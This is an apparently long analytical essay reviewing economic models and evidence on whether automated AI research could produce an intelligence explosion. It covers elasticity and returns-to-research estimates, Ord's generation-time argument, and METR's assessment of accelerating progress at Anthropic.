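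Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks comes from Aghion and his co-authors. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit and can't improve the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. This is the CES ceiling when σ is 0.5 and the scarce part has a weight of one tenth. The ceiling rules out unlimited speed, but a tenfold acceleration of AI research would still compress a decade of progress into a year, which is what many people who worry about an explosion have in mind. Thorstad also cites physical constraints, such as the heat from densely packed transistors and the billions of dollars that a new chip factory costs.

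His last general objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

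Whether growth is linear depends on the scale, though. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so if the rating rises linearly, those odds grow exponentially. The efficiency version of the research equation also avoids the problem, because it requires only more copies of a researcher that is already good enough, not greater intelligence.

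Thorstad is more persuasive against two well-known philosophical arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person, could design a computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when all the easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines.

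Nick Bostrom modeled the rate of improvement in AI as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. He let effort rise in proportion to intelligence I and recalcitrance fall as 1/I, so dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. In one version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. To justify the falling recalcitrance, he assumed that roughly constant effort had been doubling capacity every 18 months. The eighteen-fold increase in semiconductor research contradicts the assumption of constant effort. In the research equation, Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting β to zero, which would mean each improvement is no harder to find than the last.

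### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord examined which shapes the curve could take. His results support part of Verdon's claim that it is "one big exponential", but they undermine the comfort people might take from that claim.

The research equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It might be seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model, months for a new training run and decades for a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips.

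If A(n) is the system's ability after n trips, then A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where f gives the improvement from each trip. Every trip adds a finite amount. If each trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so A can't become infinite by that date, however steeply f rises. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the times of infinitely many trips to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year, the trips keep getting shorter but their total time is still infinite, so no singularity occurs however large the gains are.

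Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. This supports Verdon's view that no hyperbolic singularity is coming, and is a better argument for it than an appeal to thermodynamics.

But growth without a singularity can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 within fifteen months, but it never becomes infinite. This isn't a forecast, and real returns would be far lower. Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is a rare special case in continuous models, but Ord finds that it is the default form of accelerating growth once the self-improvement loop takes time.

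A milder example is a system that improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times better, but the curve has no singularity.

Ord suggests a plausible sequence for an explosion. Progress begins as an exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and growth accelerates. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed, then flattens as the system approaches a ceiling. An accelerationist who predicted an exponential would be right about the first and third phases but would miss the dangerous second one.

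Exponential growth could be very fast if research ran at machine speed. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, efficiency would double about every three weeks and rise 59,000-fold in a year. Ord gives a tenfold speed-up as an example of something that would be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

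Like Verdon, Ord borrows the idea of a coordinate singularity from physics, but applies it to measurement. If a system's error rate falls to zero, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its reliability reaches 100%. Some measures of AI could therefore reach infinity on a specific date without anything physically impossible happening. An infinite score on such a measure would not prove that the system was superhuman in other ways.

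Ord's results imply that a few years of data can't confirm or exclude a singularity in growth, because whether there is one depends on the whole future relationship between ability and improvement. Such data can still be evidence for or against a singularity, and two recent papers use it that way.

### Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the present loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR and eight co-authors, represents AI progress as a network. An arrow runs from each input to the output it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute raise AI capabilities, and capabilities in turn help people find better algorithms, forming a loop. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities.

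Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to this score. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

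The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at 0.56, a little over half the strength it needs. The true value is probably smaller, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

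Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating, but that the feedback loop is getting stronger and could cross the threshold in the near future. They stress that the calculation is rough, and its result depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, the same research inputs give a loop strength of about 1.2. If the true productivity gain were also twofold instead of fourfold, the strength would fall back to 0.6.

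The model can also represent most of the bottlenecks that sceptics mention. A shortage of human judgement, experimental compute, chips to run AI researchers, training compute or data could each weaken an arrow as progress continues. AI might also produce only a growth spurt, by improving some algorithms and not others. If two necessary processes each use computing power and AI nearly eliminates the amount that one of them needs, the other still needs as much as before. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance can at most double it.

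Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving much faster at tasks that have the quick, clear feedback Mukunda describes than at other tasks. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow skills, so AI research could accelerate for some time while national income barely changed, and a sceptic watching economic statistics would see nothing unusual.

By contrast, the slower loops in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data can push the total above the threshold even when the software loop alone is below it.

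### Efficiency and capability

In a model dated October 2026, Tadepalli objects that the basic research equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead uses a range of complementary research tasks. In it, AI can improve in efficiency (how much work it gets from each chip on tasks it can already do) and in capability (the share of tasks it can do).

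A software explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves and people still do a share h of the tasks, research can't exceed (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times its original level, even with unlimited AI labour. At σ = 0.5, the limit is fourfold when AI does half the tasks and a hundredfold when it does 90%. The fourfold limit is twice the one in the simple CES example, because people can move from the automated tasks to the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total research hardly grows.

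Each requirement has its own version of r, and the smaller one decides whether progress accelerates:

- for efficiency, r = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research inputs)
- for capability, r = (rate at which the human share shrinks) / ((1−σ) × growth of research inputs)

This relaxes the older condition of full automation. People can always have some tasks left, provided that their share shrinks fast enough.

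Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share that humans still do from METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In his data, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He counts only the part of the trend that comes from better software, a little under half. His central estimate of r is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency is therefore the likely binding constraint, and its r is almost exactly at the threshold.

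Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. An explosion followed in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two requirements in 80% of them. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

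His model leaves out experimental compute, which many sceptics consider the most important bottleneck, so it makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person. Believers in an explosion consider this important, and omitting it makes an explosion look harder than it may be.

The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself at the present level of automation, and conclude that it does not yet. Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued, and puts the odds at about even.

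### The founders of Mechanize

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They favour acceleration, but they argue from economics and data instead of thermodynamics. They also helped build the literature that both sides use. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on GATE, the Epoch model of AI automation from which Tadepalli takes his central value of σ. With their colleague Anson Ho, they also estimated r for computer chess at 0.83, just below the threshold.

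Erdil and Barnett's doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude is therefore a claim about parameters, which other researchers can check. They could be right even if AI becomes powerful and the economy grows quickly. An accelerationist can consistently expect enormous growth from AI while thinking that more chips, more data and wider use will contribute more to it than better algorithms on a fixed set of chips.

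One of their reasons is a possible shortage of high-quality data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the three founders' 2025 essay *How to fully automate software engineering* for the view that such a shortage could hold AI back. If so, a million automated researchers would be short of training data as well as chips. The evidence is mixed, even in the founders' own publications. A 2024 study of language models by Besiroglu, Erdil and others found that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, which implies that data will not become a bottleneck. AI might also learn to produce its own training tasks.

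### Popular claims and their economic counterparts

Several of the accelerationists' and sceptics' claims correspond closely to a parameter in these models. Others correspond to an assumption the models already make, or have no counterpart in them.

| Popular claim | Economic counterpart | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking can't replace chips and experiments (Verdon) | σ below 1 between research labour and experimental compute | That σ is low enough for a low ceiling |
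| Growth will be exponential, not hyperbolic (Verdon) | r of exactly 1, or a minimum generation time | That the doubling time is long |
| Power shortages will hold back AI on present chips (Verdon) | Fixed compute | That software can't improve on fixed chips |
| Discoveries get harder (Chollet) | β above zero | That r is below 1 |
| Intelligence isn't all you need (Mukunda) | Weak links | That the weak links are inside AI research |
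| Most of the world consists of rare cases (Casado) | A human share of tasks that shrinks slowly | That it shrinks too slowly to sustain acceleration |
| Thermodynamics forbids infinite capability (Verdon) | A distant upper limit on A | Nothing about speed follows from it |
| No central authority can control a complex world (Verdon, bayeslord) | None | That the same limit applies to AI research |

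Verdon's prediction of exponential growth shows how much the popular version of the argument leaves unspecified. In the research equation with fixed chips, growth is steadily exponential only if λ and β are exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A minimum generation time is a more plausible reason to expect exponential growth, but the growth rate would then depend on how fast machines work.

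Models of a software explosion already hold the number of chips fixed, so the power shortage counts against such an explosion only when σ is low and researchers need the missing chips for experiments.

Tadepalli's model includes the heavy tail of rare cases that Casado describes, because it assumes that long tasks become rarer according to a power law. A heavier tail leaves people with more of the work for longer. But in the range that Tadepalli considers plausible, the tail is usually too light to stop an explosion, and most of the draws that don't produce an explosion fail to do so because of efficiency.

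No parameter in these models represents the argument about central control. The closest is λ, since duplicated effort and poor coordination among a million copies of an AI would lower r. But Verdon's argument is about a single mind trying to govern a society, which is a much larger task than organising AI research.

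## Statistical estimates of the compute bottleneck

How much a shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. AI companies disclose little about how they do research, so few people have tried to measure σ for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using two models. Labour and compute replace each other easily in one model and not at all in the other.

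### What an explosion requires at each value of σ

Whitfill and Wu put labour and compute inside the research equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

F is the CES function of experimental compute, K, and research labour, L. The exponent φ is the 1−β of the earlier equation, and θ is a constant. If the stock of chips is fixed, L eventually grows in proportion to algorithm quality, A, while K stays the same.

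If σ is above 1, abundant labour makes up for scarce compute, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If σ equals 1, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−γ), where γ is the weight of compute, so r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if each proportional improvement in software is easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

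| σ | Weight of compute | Returns to research (r) needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Any | Above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | One third | Above 1.5 |
| Exactly 1 | One half | Above 2 |
| Exactly 1 | 70% | Above 3.3 |
| Below 1 | Any | No value is enough unless ideas get easier to find |

These conditions concern acceleration without end, not a large but limited speed-up.

### Inferring σ from wages and prices

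Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the companies' spending. A company that wants to keep its costs down uses more of whatever becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose staff become ten times more expensive relative to compute. At σ = 0.5, the company would respond by using about three times as much compute per employee, and at σ = 2 it would use a hundred times as much. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

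The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Most of the figures are approximations:

- **Staff.** The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
- **Wages.** DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's give them for 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
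- **Price of compute.** They used the rent that each company's cloud provider charged for the GPUs the company was probably using, converted into operations per dollar.
- **Training compute.** They added up the research group Epoch's estimates for the models each company trained in a given year. If a company released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- **Experimental compute.** They assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. The ratio comes from a report by *The Information* about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

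The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies' use of it per employee rose by an even larger factor. If this estimate is right, a shortage of chips might not stop a software intelligence explosion, although r would still have to be above 1.

### Why one change reverses the answer

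The baseline model assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research whatever the size of the models a company is building. But a company that trains very large models may have to test its ideas on large models too. In their alternative model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = xK/T.

T is training compute, and x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can trust experiments a thousandth of the size of the final model, x is 1,000. Estimating σ this way gives −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

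An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company ends up using 300 times as much of it per employee. If the lower price explains the whole increase, σ is about 2.5. Now suppose that the company's largest training runs also grew 300-fold. A test at that scale needs 300 times as much compute, so it costs 30 times as much relative to wages, yet the company runs as many tests per employee as before. Because it didn't cut back at all when the price of a test rose thirtyfold, it appears to have no substitute for tests, and σ is zero. The two models therefore differ on whether companies bought so much compute because it was cheap or because larger AI models required larger experiments.

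Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each model. The baseline model has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and it changed the estimate completely.

That test would be more convincing if they had measured experimental compute and training compute separately. They instead assumed that one was a third of the other, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant and training compute part of the quantity they are trying to explain. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed.

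They also repeated the analysis with different samples and measures.

| Version | Observations | σ in the baseline model | σ in the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

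Each observation is one company in one year, though the main sample has two more observations than the stated years add up to. The last row addresses the possibility that researchers became better at using compute, which could have raised both their wages and their use of compute even if neither input can replace the other. Local wages affect what a company pays but presumably not how its research works, so Whitfill and Wu used them to isolate the effect of price.

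They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is fair for the frontier model, but the baseline estimate of σ falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, and their model rules out an endless explosion when σ is below 1. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be on either side of 1. The practical difference is smaller than the theoretical one because, with equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 would still let research speed up roughly 300-fold.

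The frontier estimate is also imprecise. Whitfill and Wu report two standard errors for it, the larger of which is 0.42, so values of σ up to about 0.7 are compatible with the data. If σ were 0.7 and the weights were equal, unlimited labour would make research about five times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. They warn that their data are unreliable and cover only four companies, and that much of the variation comes from those companies scaling up their training over time. Their analysis also treats all researchers as equally able. They plan to run randomised trials, which could measure σ more directly.

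Both models also rely on data from years when compute grew faster than staff. They have to extrapolate from this to automated research, where a huge number of researchers would share the same chips. A CES function assumes that σ is the same in both cases, but a company that can easily use more compute to make up for a shortage of staff may find it harder to do the reverse.

### Smaller and better experiments

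Whitfill and Wu cite a summary of the debate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, who argues that a compute shortage would not prevent a software intelligence explosion. One of his reasons is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If each experiment needs a hundredth of the computing power, the same chips can run a hundred times as many.

In the frontier model, this means raising x. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x doesn't affect their conclusions, but holding x constant means assuming that AI is no better than people at learning from small tests. If x rose as AI improved, a fixed stock of chips could run more useful experiments, and the bottleneck would loosen even if σ were zero.

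Better algorithms don't automatically increase the number of useful experiments a company can run. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a company can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, so it can run ten times as many tests at last year's level. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same gain applies to full-sized training runs, so the number of tests at the current frontier doesn't change. Extra tests at last year's level help only if they still teach researchers something about this year's models. A sceptic can reply that they teach researchers nothing about how the most valuable ideas will work in this year's models.

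Davidson also argues that better researchers would choose their experiments better. Suppose a team has to test fifty ideas to find one that works. A team with better judgement might need to test only five, and would make ten times as much progress with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't capture this, because they measure the effect of having more researchers, not better ones. But even a team with perfect judgement needs one test to confirm each success, so in this example better choices could speed up progress at most fiftyfold.

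Sceptics also reply that AI companies are already short of compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says they are limited by computing power for experiments, not by researchers. It quotes a member of DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

If σ is 1 and research has constant returns to its inputs, that guess gives compute a weight of about 0.7 and labour 0.3. Ten times as many researchers would then only double the pace of research, and an explosion would need an r above 3.3. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold gain from a thousandfold speed-up in thinking implies a labour weight of nearly 0.6 and a threshold for r of about 1.8. The DeepMind guess comes from someone with direct experience of a leading AI programme, but it is a hedged remark about a tenfold change,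 and an explosion would involve much larger changes.

Third, Davidson argues that estimates of σ from other industries may not transfer to AI research. A researcher without spare chips can still analyse old results, design a better test or work out some of the mathematics, whereas a factory worker without a machine can produce very little. The estimates also reflect fairly modest changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could multiply research labour a millionfold.

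This is a good reason not to copy a low σ from manufacturing, but it doesn't show that σ is high in AI research. Extrapolation could also be wrong in the other direction, because σ might fall as compute became scarcer. Researchers may be able to replace the first half of their experiments with careful thought, but not the second half.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results still hold for large models. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, James Tillman and Davidson discussed "scale-dependent algorithms", which help only at large scale. Their examples were the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (in which a model uses only some of its parts to process each piece of text).

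Suppose a new design multiplies efficiency by (C/C₀)^0.3, where C is training compute and C₀ is the scale at which the new and old designs perform equally well. If a company's largest training runs use a million times C₀, the design brings a 63-fold gain at full scale. At a thousandth of full scale, the gain is eightfold. At a millionth there is no gain, and below that the new design is worse than the old one. A researcher who could run only the smallest tests would discard the design despite its large gain at full scale.

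Automated researchers could easily be in this position. If a million of them shared the chips that a few thousand people use now, each would have very little compute. They could run small tests that might mislead them, or wait for a turn to run a large one. Large tests also take longer, which sets a minimum for the generation time that Ord emphasises in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

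Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by looking for a trend. In the example above, the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so someone who ran tests at several sizes could extrapolate the pattern. This takes more compute than a single test, and it fails if the benefit appears suddenly or is too small to distinguish from noise.

A "small" experiment can also be large in absolute terms. A company with enough chips for a training run of 10²⁸ operations could instead run a thousand experiments the size of GPT-4's training, so testing an idea that works at that scale would take only a thousandth of the company's computing power. The objection is therefore strongest for innovations that work only at or near the largest scale yet reached.

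Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips because of scale dependence. Efficiency gains that came from using new algorithms in larger and larger training runs would shrink if the runs stopped growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. They cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025) for the related concern that a shortage of training compute could hold back AI capabilities.

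Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance can reduce this problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance on its main training task fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If this figure replaced the threefold yearly gain in their calibration, r would fall from the threshold of 1 to about 0.85. The comparison is rough because it relies on one old model and the figures may cover different years.

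### Estimates of diminishing returns

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, the software loop accelerates only if r is above 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on how returns to research change. As New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* explains, the paper divides the semiconductor industry's research spending by researchers' wages to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose nearly twentyfold after 1971, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, which matches the fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites.

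This measure counts money spent on equipment as if it had hired people. The r of about five implied by the semiconductor figures therefore measures the return to research labor and equipment together. It can't show what extra researchers would have achieved with the same laboratories, the case that matters for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

The evidence from crop research is much less favourable. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose sixfold on a broad measure that includes work on pesticides and fertilisers, and more than twentyfold on a narrow measure that counts only breeding and engineering better crops. Yet yields grew no faster. If yields double while research rises sixfold, r is only about 0.4. Cotton and wheat, however, had long periods in which a roughly constant research effort produced constant growth in yields.

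Estimates of r for software fall between those for corn and computer chips. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found an r of 0.83 for computer chess. Whitfill and Wu describe their evidence as imperfect and mixed, but it doesn't rule out an r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 1 for AI algorithms, which would rise to about 2.1 under the fastest estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07.

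The implications of these numbers depend on σ. If σ is above 1, most of them are so close to the threshold that a small error would change the answer. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r must exceed 2, and only the most optimistic estimate does. If σ is below 1, none of them is high enough for an endless explosion.

Estimates of r also depend on which inputs researchers count. Experimental compute grew quickly while AI companies were also adding research staff, and the extra compute produced some of the progress. Attributing all of the progress to the staff therefore overstates the return to labour.

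A low σ or r makes an explosion on fixed chips less likely, but other feedback loops could still accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and co-authors, models research fields that make one another more productive and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. The paper finds that the two kinds of feedback can together offset diminishing returns.

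### Rising costs and crowds of agents

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued in 2026 that AI research has diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the one before. They also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

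Each gain in capabilities takes more research than the last, which is evidence of diminishing returns but doesn't show that r is below 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, capabilities rise by the same number of points each year while research inputs triple. Each point takes three times as much research as it did a year earlier, yet r is exactly 1. The research needed per point would have to grow faster than efficiency to show that r is below 1.

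Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, thinks the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He still expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

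In his second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reports that running more AI agents in parallel helps solve many problems faster, but that the benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. In the research equation, this would mean a low λ. A million agents make a thousand times as much progress as one agent if λ is 0.5, but only about four times as much if λ is 0.1. Because r equals λ/β, halving λ also halves r.

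Naam says the experimental data are limited and the pattern could change. The pattern may also matter less for AI research than for the hardest problems in other fields. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research consists largely of easy improvements that a persistent researcher can find by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Different agents could look for different improvements. He also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work faster and never stop. But unless its experiments became smaller or better chosen, it would need about 50 times as much compute to run them.

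Better data could resolve much of this disagreement, but AI companies hold most of it. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures alone would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experimental compute is always a third of training compute. Without such figures, faster progress inside a company can't settle the disagreement. *Iron Makes Iron*, published by Hyperdimensional, notes that when METR recently found faster progress at Anthropic, some sceptics pointed out that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster.

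## Measurements inside AI companies and software firms

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam examined the public evidence and saw no intelligence explosion under way. Some of the missing data appeared less than six weeks later, when METR investigators who had seen Anthropic's internal data reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI.

### Naam's case from public evidence

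Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields. He doubts that even a fully automated self-improvement loop would cause runaway progress, partly because real AI research is harder than the benchmarks AI does so well on. He compares measured progress with the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, and argues that the real world looks nothing like them.

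He relies heavily on data that OpenAI published in September on how its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) perform on the company's own research. He reads the trend on real research tasks as flat. As Noahpinion summarises the argument, AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

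These data measure how often an agent can work alone, not how much it helps. If an agent does seven hours of an eight-hour task and a researcher spends one hour fixing its work, the task needed intervention, but the researcher still saved seven hours. The benefit from assistance can therefore rise even if agents don't work alone any more often.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites another figure from the company's September post. The tenth of its researchers who used AI most each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. This measures input, and nobody claims that their research became seven times faster. The increase fits Naam's view that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

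Naam also argues that each gain in AI's capabilities should speed up research less than the last, because returns diminish. He adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present rate of progress. That is plausible, but it weakens his next claim, that nobody can see any acceleration. If ideas are getting harder to find and AI is making up the difference, progress will look steady even while AI does much of the research. Judging the strength of the feedback loop from a steady trend requires knowing how fast progress would have slowed without AI.

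Epoch AI examined four of the public measures and found acceleration in three. The fourth, an index built from a test called WeirdML, showed none. Two straight lines fitted the other three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Within the same few months, developers also began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Progress can evidently speed up because people invent a better method, so a steeper line alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

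### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to separate these causes. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the investigators had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

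In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's list of evidence, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

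The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence too, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

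On the public version of the index, each extra point corresponds to roughly the same percentage increase in effective compute, so a straight line means exponential growth. If Anthropic's version works similarly, a line twice as steep means an exponential with half the doubling time. This is faster than the single steady exponential that Verdon predicted in 2023. But one change of slope doesn't show that the slope will keep rising, and progress could continue along the new line.

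The result depends on unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone looking only at the released models could argue, thezvi concedes, that there was one jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate of progress. The estimate was about 1.7 in an Anthropic system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks), and the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Naam's reading was therefore more reasonable on the evidence available in September than it would be now.

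METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute growing at a constant rate can explain why capabilities keep rising, but not why they have begun to rise faster. This only partly answers the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities, because METR's public conclusion is about training, and a company also buys chips to run experiments and agents. Anthropic's total computing power was also growing throughout, so its record can't show what automated researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

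Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. That percentage is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, and other causes would account for the rest. METR thinks those other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

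The report also bears on the accelerationists' claim that physical inputs will slow AI down. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is less confident in this conclusion than in its measurement. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warns that it may have missed important ones.

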